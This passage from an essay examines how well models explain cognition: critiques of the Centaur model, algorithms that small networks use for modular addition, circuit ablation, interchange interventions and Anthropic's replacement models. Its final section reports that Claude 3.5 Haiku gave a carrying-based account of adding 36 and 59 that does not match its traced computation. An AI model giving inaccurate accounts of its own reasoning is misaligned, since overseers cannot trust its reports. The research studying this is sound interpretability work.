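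Binz and colleagues did test Centaur on non-human behaviour, using an earlier study in which participants predicted the moves of either other people or an artificial agent in four economic games. The participants did much better with people. When Centaur took their place, it predicted 64 per cent of the human moves and 35 per cent of the agent's. Binz and colleagues take this as confirmation that Centaur fails to predict non-human behaviour. But the participants had the same difficulty, so the result shows that a network trained on human choices has picked up a human weakness. It leaves open Orr and colleagues' objection that the same network might predict the agent very well if it were trained on the agent's moves.

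They also doubt that Centaur does the same tasks as people. In the go/no-go task, people press a button as fast as they can when they see one colour and hold back when they see another. Centaur reads a sentence that names the colour, then predicts the words that describe the participant's response. Nobody has given people the written version to find out whether they behave as they do in the original task. When the transcript includes a response time, such as 381 milliseconds, Centaur predicts that number as text, and its prediction is unrelated to how long its own computation takes.

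Comparing a model's output with a human measurement requires a linking hypothesis, an assumption about which feature of the model corresponds to which measurement. For one analysis, Binz and colleagues assumed that people take longer when Centaur is less certain what they will choose. Across nearly four million response times, Centaur's uncertainty was a better predictor than that of Llama or the cognitive models. Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026), in *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*, warn that a good fit under one linking hypothesis may disappear under another. The result supports the claim that Centaur's uncertainty reflects which choices people find difficult, but it doesn't show that those choices are difficult for Centaur.

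The title *Not Even Wrong* refers to another concern of Orr and colleagues, that it is unclear what Centaur would have refuted if it had predicted people badly. The fault might lie in the training data, the fine-tuning method, the network's design or any of its 70 billion parameters, none of which is a hypothesis about cognition. Sternberg's response times, by contrast, ruled out a specific theory of how people search their memory.

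Binz and colleagues anticipate some of this criticism in the *Nature* paper. They say that the theory is still to come, and propose studying Centaur's internal states for ideas about how people represent knowledge. They also acknowledge that their data come mostly from Western, educated and fairly rich participants, and exclude experiments that can't be described in words. They cite the tests on changed and unfamiliar tasks, including six kinds of experiment absent from Psych-101, in response to the suspicion that Centaur has learned only patterns specific to particular experiments. Those tests answer an objection about how widely Centaur matches human behaviour, but Orr's main objection would still apply if the match were perfect on every task.

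### Removing parts of the experiment

A model could also predict people's choices without using the information that people used. Somebody who has pressed B nine times in a row will probably press B again, whatever the experiment is about. In 2025, two pairs of researchers (Xie and Zhu, and Liu and Ding) tested whether Centaur relied on such regularities. One pair gave Centaur only the participant's past choices, and the other removed the instructions or replaced them with misleading ones. Oh and Gobet (2026) report in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* that Centaur kept most of its accuracy when given only past choices or no instructions, but that each pair had examined only four experiments.

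Oh and Gobet repeated such tests on a larger scale with models of their own. They fine-tuned fourteen language models on Psych-101, the smallest with 135 million parameters and the largest with 14 billion. They then tested eight of these on 27 experiments while removing more and more of the text. To measure how much predictive success remained, they calculated

R = (ln *k* − score with text removed) / (ln *k* − score with full text),

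where *k* is the number of options and ln *k* is the score for random guessing. If a model scores 0.45 on a two-option task with the full text and 0.49 without the instructions, then R = (0.69 − 0.49)/(0.69 − 0.45), or about 0.84.

That was in fact the average R when they removed the instructions. When they also replaced the details of what participants saw and what happened afterwards with vague phrases such as "a shape" and "some points", R fell to −0.12, which is worse than guessing. With only the past choices left, it was −0.26. So these models depend heavily on what participants saw and were told about the results, and much less on the instructions.

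This is good evidence that the models use more than past choices, but weaker evidence about how well a model could predict from past choices alone. The networks had never trained on transcripts full of vague phrases, and a score below chance suggests that the strange text skewed their predictions. A fairer test would train a new model on past choices alone and measure how well it did. Gobet didn't run these tests on Centaur itself, so the larger model may use the text differently.

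In another test they shuffled the order of earlier trials. When people pick the odd one out of three unrelated objects, the order of the previous questions shouldn't matter, and shuffling it hardly changed the models' predictions. Shuffling did change the predictions in an experiment that offered people money now or later and adjusted each offer based on the last answer. The models therefore don't treat every experiment as a sequence in which order matters. But a model that ignored the earlier questions about objects would also pass the test in the object experiment.

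Oh and Gobet also settled whether a model with 500 million parameters might do as well as Centaur, a question Orr and colleagues had raised. On new participants in experiments from the training data, a model with 600 million parameters matched a reproduction of Centaur once it had large enough adapters. In 18 experiments outside the training data, larger models did clearly better. Only three of the fourteen fine-tuned models predicted people in these experiments better than the best model without fine-tuning, although all fourteen had done so in experiments from the training data. Much of what these models learn from fine-tuning is therefore specific to the experiments in Psych-101.

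### A ceiling for theories

Oh and Gobet agree that models like Centaur explain nothing about how people make choices, but they defend using such models to find out how much a theory leaves unexplained.

Suppose 70 per cent of people prefer lottery A to lottery B, and a theory predicts 60 per cent. Its average score will be

−(0.7 × ln 0.6 + 0.3 × ln 0.4) ≈ 0.63.

Most of that error is unavoidable. Even a theory that predicted exactly 70 per cent would score 0.61 unless it used information about the individuals, so a better theory could reduce the error by only about 0.02. Psychologists call the best achievable result the noise ceiling. In many experiments they can't measure it directly, because each participant faces a different series of events and few situations repeat. A network trained on data from many thousands of people can provide an estimate.

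The estimate can show that a theory is incomplete, but not that it is complete. If Centaur predicts choices that the theory misses, those choices were predictable. If Centaur misses them too, they may be random, or Centaur may have failed to find the pattern. Oh and Gobet consider such estimates trustworthy only for the kinds of experiment in the training data.

Binz and colleagues used Centaur in this way to improve a theory of how people choose between two products. Four experts each rate both products as positive or negative, and they are right 90, 80, 70 and 60 per cent of the time. The original study had considered three strategies: adding up the positive ratings weighted by each expert's accuracy, counting the positive ratings, or following the most accurate expert who rated the two products differently. Binz and colleagues gave DeepSeek-R1, a language model that writes out its reasoning,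 the data and asked it to explain the choices. It suggested that people count the positive ratings and follow the most accurate expert only if there is a tie.

This rule beat the three original strategies but not Centaur. It scored 181.7 on the Akaike information criterion, a measure of fit that penalises adjustable parameters, while Centaur scored 72.5 (lower is better). Binz and colleagues looked at the ten choices where Centaur had the greatest advantage. In all of them, the participant chose the product with fewer positive ratings but the support of a better expert. For example, experts 1 and 4 liked product A, experts 2, 3 and 4 liked product B, and the participant chose A.

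They therefore replaced the strict rule with a blend that gives weight σ to following the best expert and 1 − σ to counting. For the best-expert part, they gave the four ratings weights of 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. Product A leads by 1.125 to 0.875 on these weights, while B leads by 3 to 2 on the count, so the blend favours A if σ is above 0.8. The blend, whose workings anybody can see, scored 71.7, which is about as good as Centaur's score.

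This is a success for the method. However, Binz and colleagues also conclude that people combine simple rules instead of adding up weighted ratings, which their data cannot show. The blend is itself a weighted sum, in which the four experts have weights of 1, 1 − 0.5σ, 1 − 0.75σ and 1 − 0.875σ. If σ is 0.9, the weights are 1, 0.55, 0.325 and 0.2125. A person who applied both rules and averaged the results would make every choice with the same probability as a person who weighted the experts' ratings by these amounts, so the two procedures are weakly equivalent. The blend beat the original weighted strategy because that strategy's weights were fixed in advance and too close to equal. Centaur helped to find a better description of the choices, but distinguishing the two procedures would take other evidence, such as response times or records of which ratings people look at first.

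### From Centaur's mechanism to a person's

Researchers can examine and alter every number in Centaur, which they can't do with a person. Binz and colleagues suggest using established methods for analysing language models to find out how Centaur represents knowledge, and then testing whether people represent it the same way. The second step is essential because, as Rosenbloom (2025) remarks in *A Qualitative Comparative Evaluation of Cognitive and Generative Theories*, explaining such a system at best gives a theory of that system.

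Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, explain why better models and better analysis don't remove this limit. Scientists check a model by comparing its predictions with what happens in the world, and check an explanation of the model by comparing it with the model. Neither comparison involves how the real system produces its behaviour, so even perfect results on both can't show whether the model works the same way. For instance, a complete and accurate diagram of the table program would not show how the carrying program adds.

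Oh and Jin accept that the analysis can suggest how people's minds might work. But they say a claim about how minds actually work needs support from other evidence, such as an independently supported theory, similar systems whose workings are already known, or interventions on the system being studied.

The two-step task can illustrate such evidence. If researchers found that Centaur stores where each spaceship usually flies, and that altering this information changed its choices as expected, they would have established part of Centaur's mechanism. To test whether people store the same information, an experimenter could tell them halfway through that the two ships had swapped routes. People who know the routes should switch ships immediately, while people who have only learned which ship tends to lead to rewards will need several more trips. If people switch immediately, the experimenter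 could give them a demanding memory task at the same time and see whether it impairs their use of the routes more than their learning from rewards. Each result would be stronger evidence if rival accounts of the task predicted a different one.

Comparing several networks would also help. Shah and colleagues recommend varying the design and training of models, and disabling parts of them, to find out which features a model needs to behave like people. Oh and Gobet's eight main models are a good place to start because their scores on familiar experiments are so close, ranging from 0.509 to 0.537. If some of them stored the spaceships' routes and others did not, these scores would give no reason to think that people resemble one group more than the other. Even if all eight stored the routes, people might still do the task another way.

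By the reasoning behind Evans's test, if the same mechanism guides people in two different experiments, those who use it poorly in one should tend to use it poorly in the other. Psych-101 can't be used to check this because, as Oh and Gobet point out, no participant can be followed from one experiment to another. The same is true of its successor, Psych-201, although it is 3.5 times as large.

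## Small networks trained to add: the same answers from different algorithms

Researchers can examine a small neural network as fully as they can examine Centaur, and if its task is simple enough they can also test it on every possible input. One such task is addition modulo a prime number *p*, which means adding two whole numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by *p*. Modulo 5, for example, 4 + 3 = 2. The network gives each of the *p* possible answers a score, called a logit, and chooses the answer with the highest score. If *p* is 59, there are only 3,481 pairs of inputs, so researchers can check that two networks give the same answer for every pair and then find out whether they add in the same way.

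### The clock algorithm

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how a small transformer adds two numbers modulo 113. A transformer is the type of network behind most language models. This one has an attention layer, which combines information from the two numbers, followed by a layer of 512 neurons.

The network represents each number *a* as a point on a circle, with coordinates (cos *wa*, sin *wa*), where *w* = 2π*k*/*p* and *k* is a whole number called the frequency. If *k* is 1, the numbers go round in order like the hours on a clock. The network then combines the two points using the rules

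cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos *wa* cos *wb* − sin *wa* sin *wb*

sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin *wa* cos *wb* + cos *wa* sin *wb*,

which add the two angles. Finally, it gives each possible answer *c* the score

cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)).

This is highest, at 1, when *c* is the correct remainder.

In addition modulo 5 with *k* = 1, each step round the circle is 72°, so 4 is at 288° and 3 is at 216°. Adding these angles gives 504°, which is one full turn plus 144°, the position of 2. The score is 1 for the answer 2, 0.31 for 1 and 3, and −0.81 for 0 and 4.

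With 113 numbers on the circle, the nearest wrong answers would score 0.998, almost as much as the right one. The network therefore uses five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and adds their scores. Each frequency puts the numbers in a different order round the circle, so a wrong answer that scores well on one circle usually scores badly on another.

### The pizza algorithm

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, gave the first algorithm its name and discovered a second. They trained two kinds of transformer to add modulo 59. In one, attention worked normally. In the other, they fixed it so that both inputs always had equal weight. The clock algorithm has to multiply the coordinates of the two points together, and attention is well suited to that. With attention fixed, the network took the average of the two points instead:

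cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2) × (cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2), sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2)).

For 4 + 3 modulo 5, the average of the points at 288° and 216° is at 252°, 0.81 of the way from the centre of the circle to the edge. Doubling the angle gives 504°, or 144°, which again is the position of 2. The averages for 0 + 2 and 1 + 1 are both at 72°, directly across the centre from 252°, and doubling 72° also gives 144°. So the averages for all pairs with the same sum are on one line through the centre, and the network has to determine which line an average is on. The regions closest to each line look like slices of pizza.

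The neurons can double an angle without multiplying, because |cos *t*| − |sin *t*| is always within 0.17 of cos 2*t*. Each neuron outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, so two neurons, one given *x* and the other −*x*, add up to |*x*|. In the simplest version of the algorithm that Zhong and colleagues describe, this rough doubling gives the answer 2 a score of 0.63 for 4 + 3, and no other answer more than 0.21. With exact doubling, the score for each answer *c* would be

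|cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)).

This is the clock's score multiplied by a number that depends on how far apart the two inputs are.

### Telling them apart by their scores

The table shows the score each algorithm gives the correct answer for every pair that adds up to 2 modulo 5, using one circle and exact doubling.

| Sum | Clock | Pizza |
|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
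| 3 + 4 and 4 + 3 | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| 0 + 2 and 2 + 0 | 1.00 | 0.31 |

Both algorithms still rank the correct answer first every time, because multiplying all the scores for a pair of inputs by the same positive number doesn't change their order. So accuracy can't distinguish them, and both of Zhong's networks had perfect accuracy. But anyone who can see the scores can check whether they depend on the difference between the inputs.

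Zhong and colleagues measured how much the correct answer's score depends on the difference between the two inputs. They took the spread of these scores among pairs with the same difference and divided it by the spread among all pairs, so a result near 0 means that the difference almost completely determines the score. The result was 0.17 for the network with fixed attention and 0.85 for the other. They also compared how a small change to each input's point affected a score. The two effects should be the same if the network only averages the points, and they were 99 per cent similar in the first network and 33 per cent in the second.

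Zhong and colleagues found further evidence by removing all but one circle from the first network's representation of its inputs. The pizza formula then accounted for 99 per cent of the variation in the network's scores, and the clock formula for about 75 per cent. The network also began to fail on pairs nearly opposite each other on the circle, whose average is so close to the centre that its direction is hard to read. With three circles left, the first network got 91.4 per cent of sums right, while the second still got them all.

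However, this evidence doesn't establish every step. Zhong and colleagues proved that the factor involving *a* − *b* appears whenever a function treats the inputs alike and only adds up multiples of their sines and cosines. They therefore define the pizza algorithm by its pattern of scores, not by the exact circuit that produces it. As Chun Hei Yip and colleagues point out in *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024), Zhong and colleagues also confirmed the doubling step only by listing the neuron layer's outputs for all possible inputs. One step in their explanation of the mechanism therefore still rested on a behavioural match. Yip and colleagues then explained that step as a form of numerical integration, in which the neurons together approximate the area under a curve.

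Many networks used neither algorithm. Only 34 per cent of the one-layer transformers that Zhong and colleagues trained arranged the numbers in clear circles. Others arranged them along a line or a more complicated curve, and they left most of these unexplained. When Zhong and colleagues gradually strengthened attention from fixed to normal, the networks shifted from the pizza algorithm to the clock algorithm. Some networks may use both, one on some circles and the other on the rest.

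### One algorithm or two?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that the clock and the pizza are two versions of one more abstract algorithm. They compare it to the Chinese remainder theorem, a result in number theory. Any whole number from 0 to 90 is determined by its remainders after dividing by 7 and by 13. If those remainders are 3 and 10, the number must be 10. One can therefore add modulo 91 by adding modulo 7 and modulo 13 separately, then finding the only number from 0 to 90 that fits both results.

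A prime can't be split up in this way, but a network that adds modulo a prime can do something similar. In a network that adds modulo 66, a neuron that responds to *a* with strength cos(2π × 11*a*/66) responds equally to 0, 6, 12 and every other multiple of 6. Modulo 67, the corresponding neuron responds to 0 with strength 1 and to 6 with strength 0.996, so it groups numbers that are nearly equivalent rather than exactly equivalent. McCracken and colleagues propose that each frequency narrows the answer down to such a group, and that the right answer is the one number that all the groups share.

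Their theory predicts that the number of frequencies a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. They found this logarithmic growth in clock networks, pizza networks and plain networks without attention. All three kinds also tended to use frequencies that divide the modulus exactly, when there were any. In the plain networks, they could replace every neuron with a fitted combination of waves and keep perfect accuracy.

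So a network must do more than add correctly to fit the abstract algorithm. The algorithm excludes look-up tables, for example, and networks that use every possible frequency, as some plain one-layer networks do. But it doesn't specify how a network combines the two inputs, which was the difference between the clock and the pizza.

Later that year, largely the same group made a stronger claim in *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025). They downloaded a clock network and a pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had trained, grouped the neurons by frequency, and examined the input to each group. In both networks, these inputs formed the same filled disc that averaging two points on a circle would produce, and the neurons responded most strongly when *a* and *b* were close together on the circle. After comparing hundreds of trained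 networks, they concluded that the clock "does not occur naturally in practice". The exception to the general pattern was a network that received the two numbers side by side and kept the position of each separately, in a shape like the surface of a ring doughnut.

This is strong evidence that the two networks share an early stage, but whether they match depends on what one compares. Their answers are identical, the inputs to their neurons look the same, and both fit McCracken's abstract algorithm, but their final scores differ. A closer look doesn't always reveal more differences, since Zhong and colleagues found a difference in the outputs and Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found a similarity inside the networks.

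The choice of description can also make a simple mechanism look complicated. Networks that multiply modulo a prime seemed to use nearly every frequency, which suggested a messier method than the one for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) says this was because researchers had looked for the wrong kind of wave. Modulo 7, every number except 0 is a power of 3: 4 is 3⁴, 5 is 3⁵ and 6 is 3³. To multiply 4 by 5, add the exponents to get 9, which is equivalent to 3 because the powers repeat every six steps. The answer is 3³, or 6. Relabelling each number by its exponent turns multiplication into addition on a clock, and under these labels the networks use only a few frequencies.

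### Removing everything else

A circuit is a part of a network that researchers propose as the mechanism of one behaviour. They usually test it by removing, or ablating, everything else and measuring how much of the behaviour remains. Nanda and colleagues ablated frequencies, and found that the network did no better than chance without the five used by their proposed algorithm, but slightly better than before without the other 95 per cent.

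The same tests also revealed a change during training that the network's accuracy did not show. Nanda and colleagues trained their network on 30 per cent of the possible sums. It soon got all of these right but did badly on the rest, as a look-up table would. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on the other sums rose sharply to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

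But when Nanda and colleagues kept only the five important frequencies, or removed only those, they found that the clock algorithm had developed gradually before the jump. The jump came as a penalty on large parameters removed what the network had memorised. For a while, the network contained both a partial look-up table and a general method that worked on any sum, but tests on new sums showed little sign of the general method.

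The best-known early test of a circuit in a language model uses sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2023), Kevin Wang and colleagues traced this behaviour in GPT-2 small to 26 of its 144 attention heads, the units that move information between words. Roughly, some heads detect that "John" has appeared twice, others use this to turn attention away from "John", and a third group copies the remaining name.

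They scored the circuit by the difference between the logits for the two names. In the full model this difference averaged 3.56, which makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". With only the circuit working normally, it averaged 3.10, which makes "Mary" 22 times as probable. The circuit therefore recovered 3.10/3.56, or 87 per cent, of the full model's preference for the right name.

That score of 87 per cent means little without a description of how the researchers removed the other heads. Wang and colleagues replaced each head's output with its average over similar sentences in which no name was repeated. The rest of the network could still supply general information about the sentence, but not which name had appeared twice. Setting the outputs to zero would have removed the general information too. Joseph Miller, Bilal Chughtai and William Saunders showed in 2024 that such scores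 change a great deal with these choices, including whether researchers remove whole heads or only the connections between them. A circuit can score more than 100 per cent if it leaves out parts that work against the behaviour, and GPT-2 small has heads that lower the score the model gives the correct name.

### Matching the steps as well as the outputs

A high score after ablation shows that the circuit is enough to produce most of the behaviour in those conditions, but not that the researchers are right about what each part does. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, therefore distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network. It is explanatorily faithful if its intermediate states also closely match the network's at each layer, over a stated set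 of inputs. The distinction is close to the one between weak and strong equivalence, except that the match can be partial.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi observe that a record of every calculation a network performs on an input always provides a perfectly accurate explanation. Such a record doesn't help anyone understand the network. A useful explanation has to leave things out, and they argue that how much it can leave out depends on its purpose. Guaranteeing that a system is safe requires more precision than making a rough change to its behaviour.

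They also claim that each network has one true explanation of this kind. They adapt a well-known defence of scientific theories, that it would be a miracle if a theory predicted so much correctly and were badly wrong. On their view, an explanation is probably close to the truth if it correctly predicts a network's states at every layer and how those states respond to interventions. That is reasonable, but it doesn't show that only one explanation could pass these tests. For example, they suggest that Nanda's account of modular addition, which Moisescu-Pareja and McCracken dispute, might count as explanatorily faithful.

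An interchange intervention tests whether a network has a state that does the same job as a particular step in an algorithm. Suppose someone thinks a network adds by carrying digits. They run it on 47 + 38, which needs a carry, and then on 41 + 38, which doesn't. During the second run, they replace the state that supposedly holds the carry with the one from the first run. An algorithm that carries digits would now output 89 instead of 79. If the network does too, that supports their hypothesis.

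Atticus Geiger and his co-authors developed this test for neural networks. Its score, interchange intervention accuracy, is the proportion of these swaps after which the network gives the same answer as the algorithm. Kallini's team used the same technique when they copied states between sentences with singular and plural subjects. The test is stricter than ablation because the algorithm must predict which wrong answer the network will give, not just that it will fail.

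### Several explanations that pass the same test

Even so, Maxime Méloux and colleagues showed in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) that more than one explanation can pass, using networks small enough to search almost exhaustively. One task was "exclusive or", where the answer is yes if exactly one of two inputs is on. There are several ways to compute this. One is to check that at least one input is on and that they are not both on. Another is to check separately whether only the first is on and whether only the second is on.

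Méloux and colleagues tried both of the usual approaches. When they looked for a circuit first and then interpreted it, they found many circuits that reproduced the network's answers perfectly, each with many possible interpretations. When they started with an algorithm and looked for it in the network, different algorithms fitted, and the same algorithm could fit in different parts of the network. They found this ambiguity even though they could see and change everything inside the network, whereas Moore's result about finite machines applied to observers who see only outputs.

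Some of these explanations may be compatible, since two circuits can back each other up and one description can be a more detailed version of another. But others assign different intermediate steps to the same neurons. A researcher who stopped at the first successful explanation would not know the alternatives existed.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), by Denis Sutter and colleagues, identified a more general problem. An interchange intervention requires a mapping that specifies which state of the network corresponds to each step of the algorithm. Sutter and colleagues proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, any algorithm can be mapped onto any network if there is no limit on how complicated the mapping can be. They also tested language models with random parameters, which could not do the task with Mary and John. With a powerful enough mapping, these models still scored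 100 per cent for interchange intervention accuracy.

The adding table shows how this can happen. It has no carry, but a researcher could define "giving it a carry" as moving from the cell for 41 + 38 to the cell for 51 + 38. The table would then give 89, as the carrying program would if given a carry. With a suitable rule for every case, the table would pass nearly all such tests. But the researcher's mapping would be doing the carrying, because it has to compute when a carry is needed and how it changes the answer.

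The obvious remedy is to allow only simple mappings. Most researchers use linear ones, in which each step of the algorithm corresponds to a direction in the network's internal states. This restriction keeps random models from passing the interchange test, but it assumes that networks store information as directions. A linear mapping will miss anything stored in a more complicated form. Sutter and colleagues conclude that an interchange test is informative only when combined with a view about how networks encode information, and that this view needs its own evidence.

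Méloux and colleagues suggest either accepting any explanation that lets people predict and control the network, even if it isn't unique, or requiring an explanation to meet several criteria at once. The first option is enough for an engineer who wants to change a network's behaviour in a known setting. It is less satisfactory for predicting what the network will do in a new setting, where the surviving explanations may give different predictions. An untrained network is a useful control with either option, because if a method finds the algorithm there too, its result is no evidence of what the trained network learned.

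### Replacement models

Large language models are too complicated for researchers to list all the possible circuits. Their neurons are also hard to interpret, because one neuron often responds to many unrelated things. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Emmanuel Ameisen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic therefore built a second, more readable model, which they call a replacement model. It replaces the original model's neurons with a large set of units called features, which are trained to reproduce the outputs of the original's neuron layers. Only a few features are active at a time, and many have a recognisable meaning, such as a word or a topic.

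On a varied set of texts, their best replacement for an 18-layer language model chose the same next token as the original about half the time. It matches the original's behaviour much worse than a network typically matches another of the same size that it is trained to imitate, but people can follow its steps.

To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues correct the replacement model so that its output exactly matches the original model's. At each layer and token, they add an error term equal to the difference between what the original neurons produced and what the features produced. They also copy the original's attention patterns for that prompt instead of explaining them. Because these corrections guarantee that the outputs match, the match is no evidence that the features are right.

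The error terms stand for everything in the neuron layers that the features don't capture. Like Dennett's list of exceptions to a pattern of bars, they make the description exact but no more insightful. If most of the influence on an answer passes through error terms, the diagram of features explains little of that answer. Even if the errors are small, the features might reach the right output by different steps from the neurons they replace.

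Ameisen and colleagues therefore test their diagrams on the original model. They strengthen or suppress a feature's direction in the model's internal states and check whether later features and the answer change as the diagram predicts. A successful test supports that part of the diagram for that prompt. Anthropic's researchers reported that their method gave them a satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. One of these was a two-digit addition, and the steps they traced differed from the model's explanation of how it had added the numbers.

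## A language model's account of how it added two numbers

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, added 36 and 59 to get 95. They also asked the model how it had reached that answer.

### Two paths to 95

Lindsey and colleagues found that the model computes the sum along two paths at once. One path estimates the size of the sum. Features that respond to the approximate size of each number activate a feature for adding a number near 36 to one near 60, which activates another for a sum near 92. The other path finds only the last digit. A feature that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9 promotes answers that end in 5. They compare this feature to an entry in a look-up table, and note that many people have also memorised the sums of single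 digits.

The two paths together determine the answer, although neither contains it. The numbers ending in 5 on either side of the estimate, 92, are 85 and 95, and 95 is closer. This works whenever the estimate is less than 5 away from the true sum. The model doesn't need to carry a 1 from the units to the tens, because the estimate already reflects the full size of both numbers.

To test this account, Anthropic's researchers reversed groups of features, setting each to the negative of its normal value. Reversing the features for either number's last digit suppressed the whole last-digit path but left the features for a sum near 92 mostly intact. Reversing the features for approximate size did the opposite. This is good evidence that the paths are separate, unlike in schoolbook addition, where the tens digit depends on whether the units carry.

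Reversing the features for a final 6 also changed the answer: the model confidently answered 98, as if it were adding 9 and 9 in the units. But reversing the features for a final 9 made it answer 91, when adding 6 and 6 in the units would have given a final 2. The researchers warn against reading much into these particular digits.

The look-up feature also works in text that contains no written sum. In one list of references, the model had to predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal began in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature for 6 and 9 with the one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

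These changed answers don't rule out carrying, because 9 + 9 needs a carry just as 6 + 9 does, and the carrying program would also print 98 for 39 + 59. Swapping in a pair that needs no carry, such as 1 and 2, would be more informative. A model that carried would then answer 83, because it would add only 3 + 5 in the tens column, while a model with the two paths should answer 93, the number ending in 3 that is closest to its estimate.

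The tracing also left out parts of the computation. Because the replacement model copies the original's attention patterns, the trace can't explain how the model brought the two numbers together. The features reproduced the output of Haiku's neurons with an average error of about 22 per cent, and the published diagram omits weaker features. The diagram also shows a third path, of intermediate precision, that helps to estimate the size of the sum, so describing only two paths simplifies it further.

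Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark studied other language models and described addition differently. They found that the models represent a number by its size and by its remainders after division by 2, 5, 10 and 100, and proposed that the models add by a version of the clock algorithm. Like Anthropic's description, theirs doesn't include a carried 1. Anthropic's researchers think the features they found may be precise and imprecise versions of the same method.

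### In what sense the account is false

Lindsey and colleagues asked the model for the sum in one word, and it answered 95. When they asked it to explain briefly how it got that, it replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens, 3 + 5 + 1, to get 9. They also traced the answer of 95 in this conversation and found the same set of features as for the bare sum, so asking in words had not made the model switch to carrying.

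The reply's arithmetic is correct, and it is a good reply if "how did you get that?" is a request for a justification, since anybody can follow the steps and confirm that 95 is right. But it is false as a description of the computation. The model does combine the 6 and the 9 in one step, but the trace shows it finding only that their sum ends in 5, not that it is 15. The trace contains no carried 1 and no separate addition of 3 and 5, and the reply leaves out the estimate. Nothing in the reply is wrong if the computation is described at the coarsest level, as the single step "add the two numbers".

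Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to two kinds of learning. The model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but it learned to add because training strengthened whatever internal steps improved its predictions. Nothing in this process makes the explanation agree with the steps. This is plausible, but they traced only how the model reached its answer, so they have not shown how it produced its sentence about carrying.

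Even a true account might not come from any knowledge of the computation. If someone programmed the carrying program to print the same stored sentence after every sum, the sentence would be a faithful report for 36 + 59, but the program would still print it after its carry had broken. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, therefore sets four conditions for introspection:

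- The description must be accurate.
- It must depend on the state it describes, so that a different state would have led to a different description.
- That dependence must be internal. A model that notices something odd in its own earlier output and draws a conclusion is doing what any reader could do.
- The model must register the state in some form before reporting it. A model that begins "I am thinking about" and then gives in to an impulse to write "love" has not done so.

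Claude's account of carrying fails the first condition. The program's stored sentence meets the first and fails the second.

### People who explain what they did not do

People also give sensible but false accounts of their own thinking. In "Telling More Than We Can Know" (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment presented to passers-by as a consumer survey. They laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a row and asked 52 people which pair was the best quality, and why. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, yet nobody gave its position as a reason. When asked whether position could have affected their choice, virtually everyone denied it, and many seemed to think they had misunderstood the question.

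Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgements, and mostly explain their choices using common beliefs about why people choose things. On this view, a shopper who praises the fabric is doing much the same thing as Claude did when it described carrying. But Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people know a good deal about the contents of their minds, such as what they are attending to, feeling and planning to do.

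Critics thought the experiments supported a much narrower conclusion. In 1978 Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller pointed out that many of the effects appeared only when researchers compared groups of people. A single shopper who saw one row of stockings could not make that comparison. Smith and Miller also argued that the theory was hard to refute, because Nisbett and Wilson could attribute any correct report to a lucky match between the person's beliefs and the real cause.

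Position may also have affected the shoppers' choices through something they could report. Nisbett and Wilson suggested that people looked from left to right and, from a habit of shopping around, put off choosing until they had seen the later pairs. A shopper who said that the last pair seemed a little better might have described her impression correctly without knowing what caused it. The experimenters also chose influences that people were likely to miss, so we can't tell from their results how often people are wrong about ordinary decisions. Ericsson and Simon's defence of thinking aloud covers many of those decisions. Similarly, one misdescribed sum doesn't establish how often Claude misdescribes how it adds, and Lindsey and colleagues call their cases existence proofs.

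*One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (Šekrst, 2026) compares language models' written reasoning with a more extreme human case. Surgeons sometimes treat severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the main connection between the two halves of the brain. The psychologist Michael Gazzaniga and his colleagues showed the word "walk" to only the right hemisphere of a patient who had had this surgery, and the patient stood up and began to walk. His left hemisphere, which controls speech, had not received the word. When asked why he was walking, the patient said he was going to get a Coke.

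In another test, in the 1970s, Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed a chicken's claw to a patient's left hemisphere and a snowy scene to his right hemisphere, then asked him to point to related pictures. His right hand, which the left hemisphere controls, chose a chicken, and his left hand chose a shovel. The patient explained that the claw went with the chicken, and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

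In these cases the experimenters knew the real cause because they had supplied it. The patients spoke as confidently as if they knew it too. But surgery had cut the connection that normally carries the information, so these cases can't show how often people with intact brains are just as confident without knowing the real cause.

The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene, Lionel Naccache and colleagues (2026) draw the comparison with addition directly in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They cite both Gazzaniga and experiments on choice blindness, in which an experimenter secretly swaps the item a person chose for another, and the person then explains a choice they never made. They add that people do have genuine introspection, but mostly for slow, step-by-step calculations. Schoolbook addition is such a calculation. A person who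 carries a 1 has to remember it for a moment, so an adult who gave Claude's explanation would probably be right.

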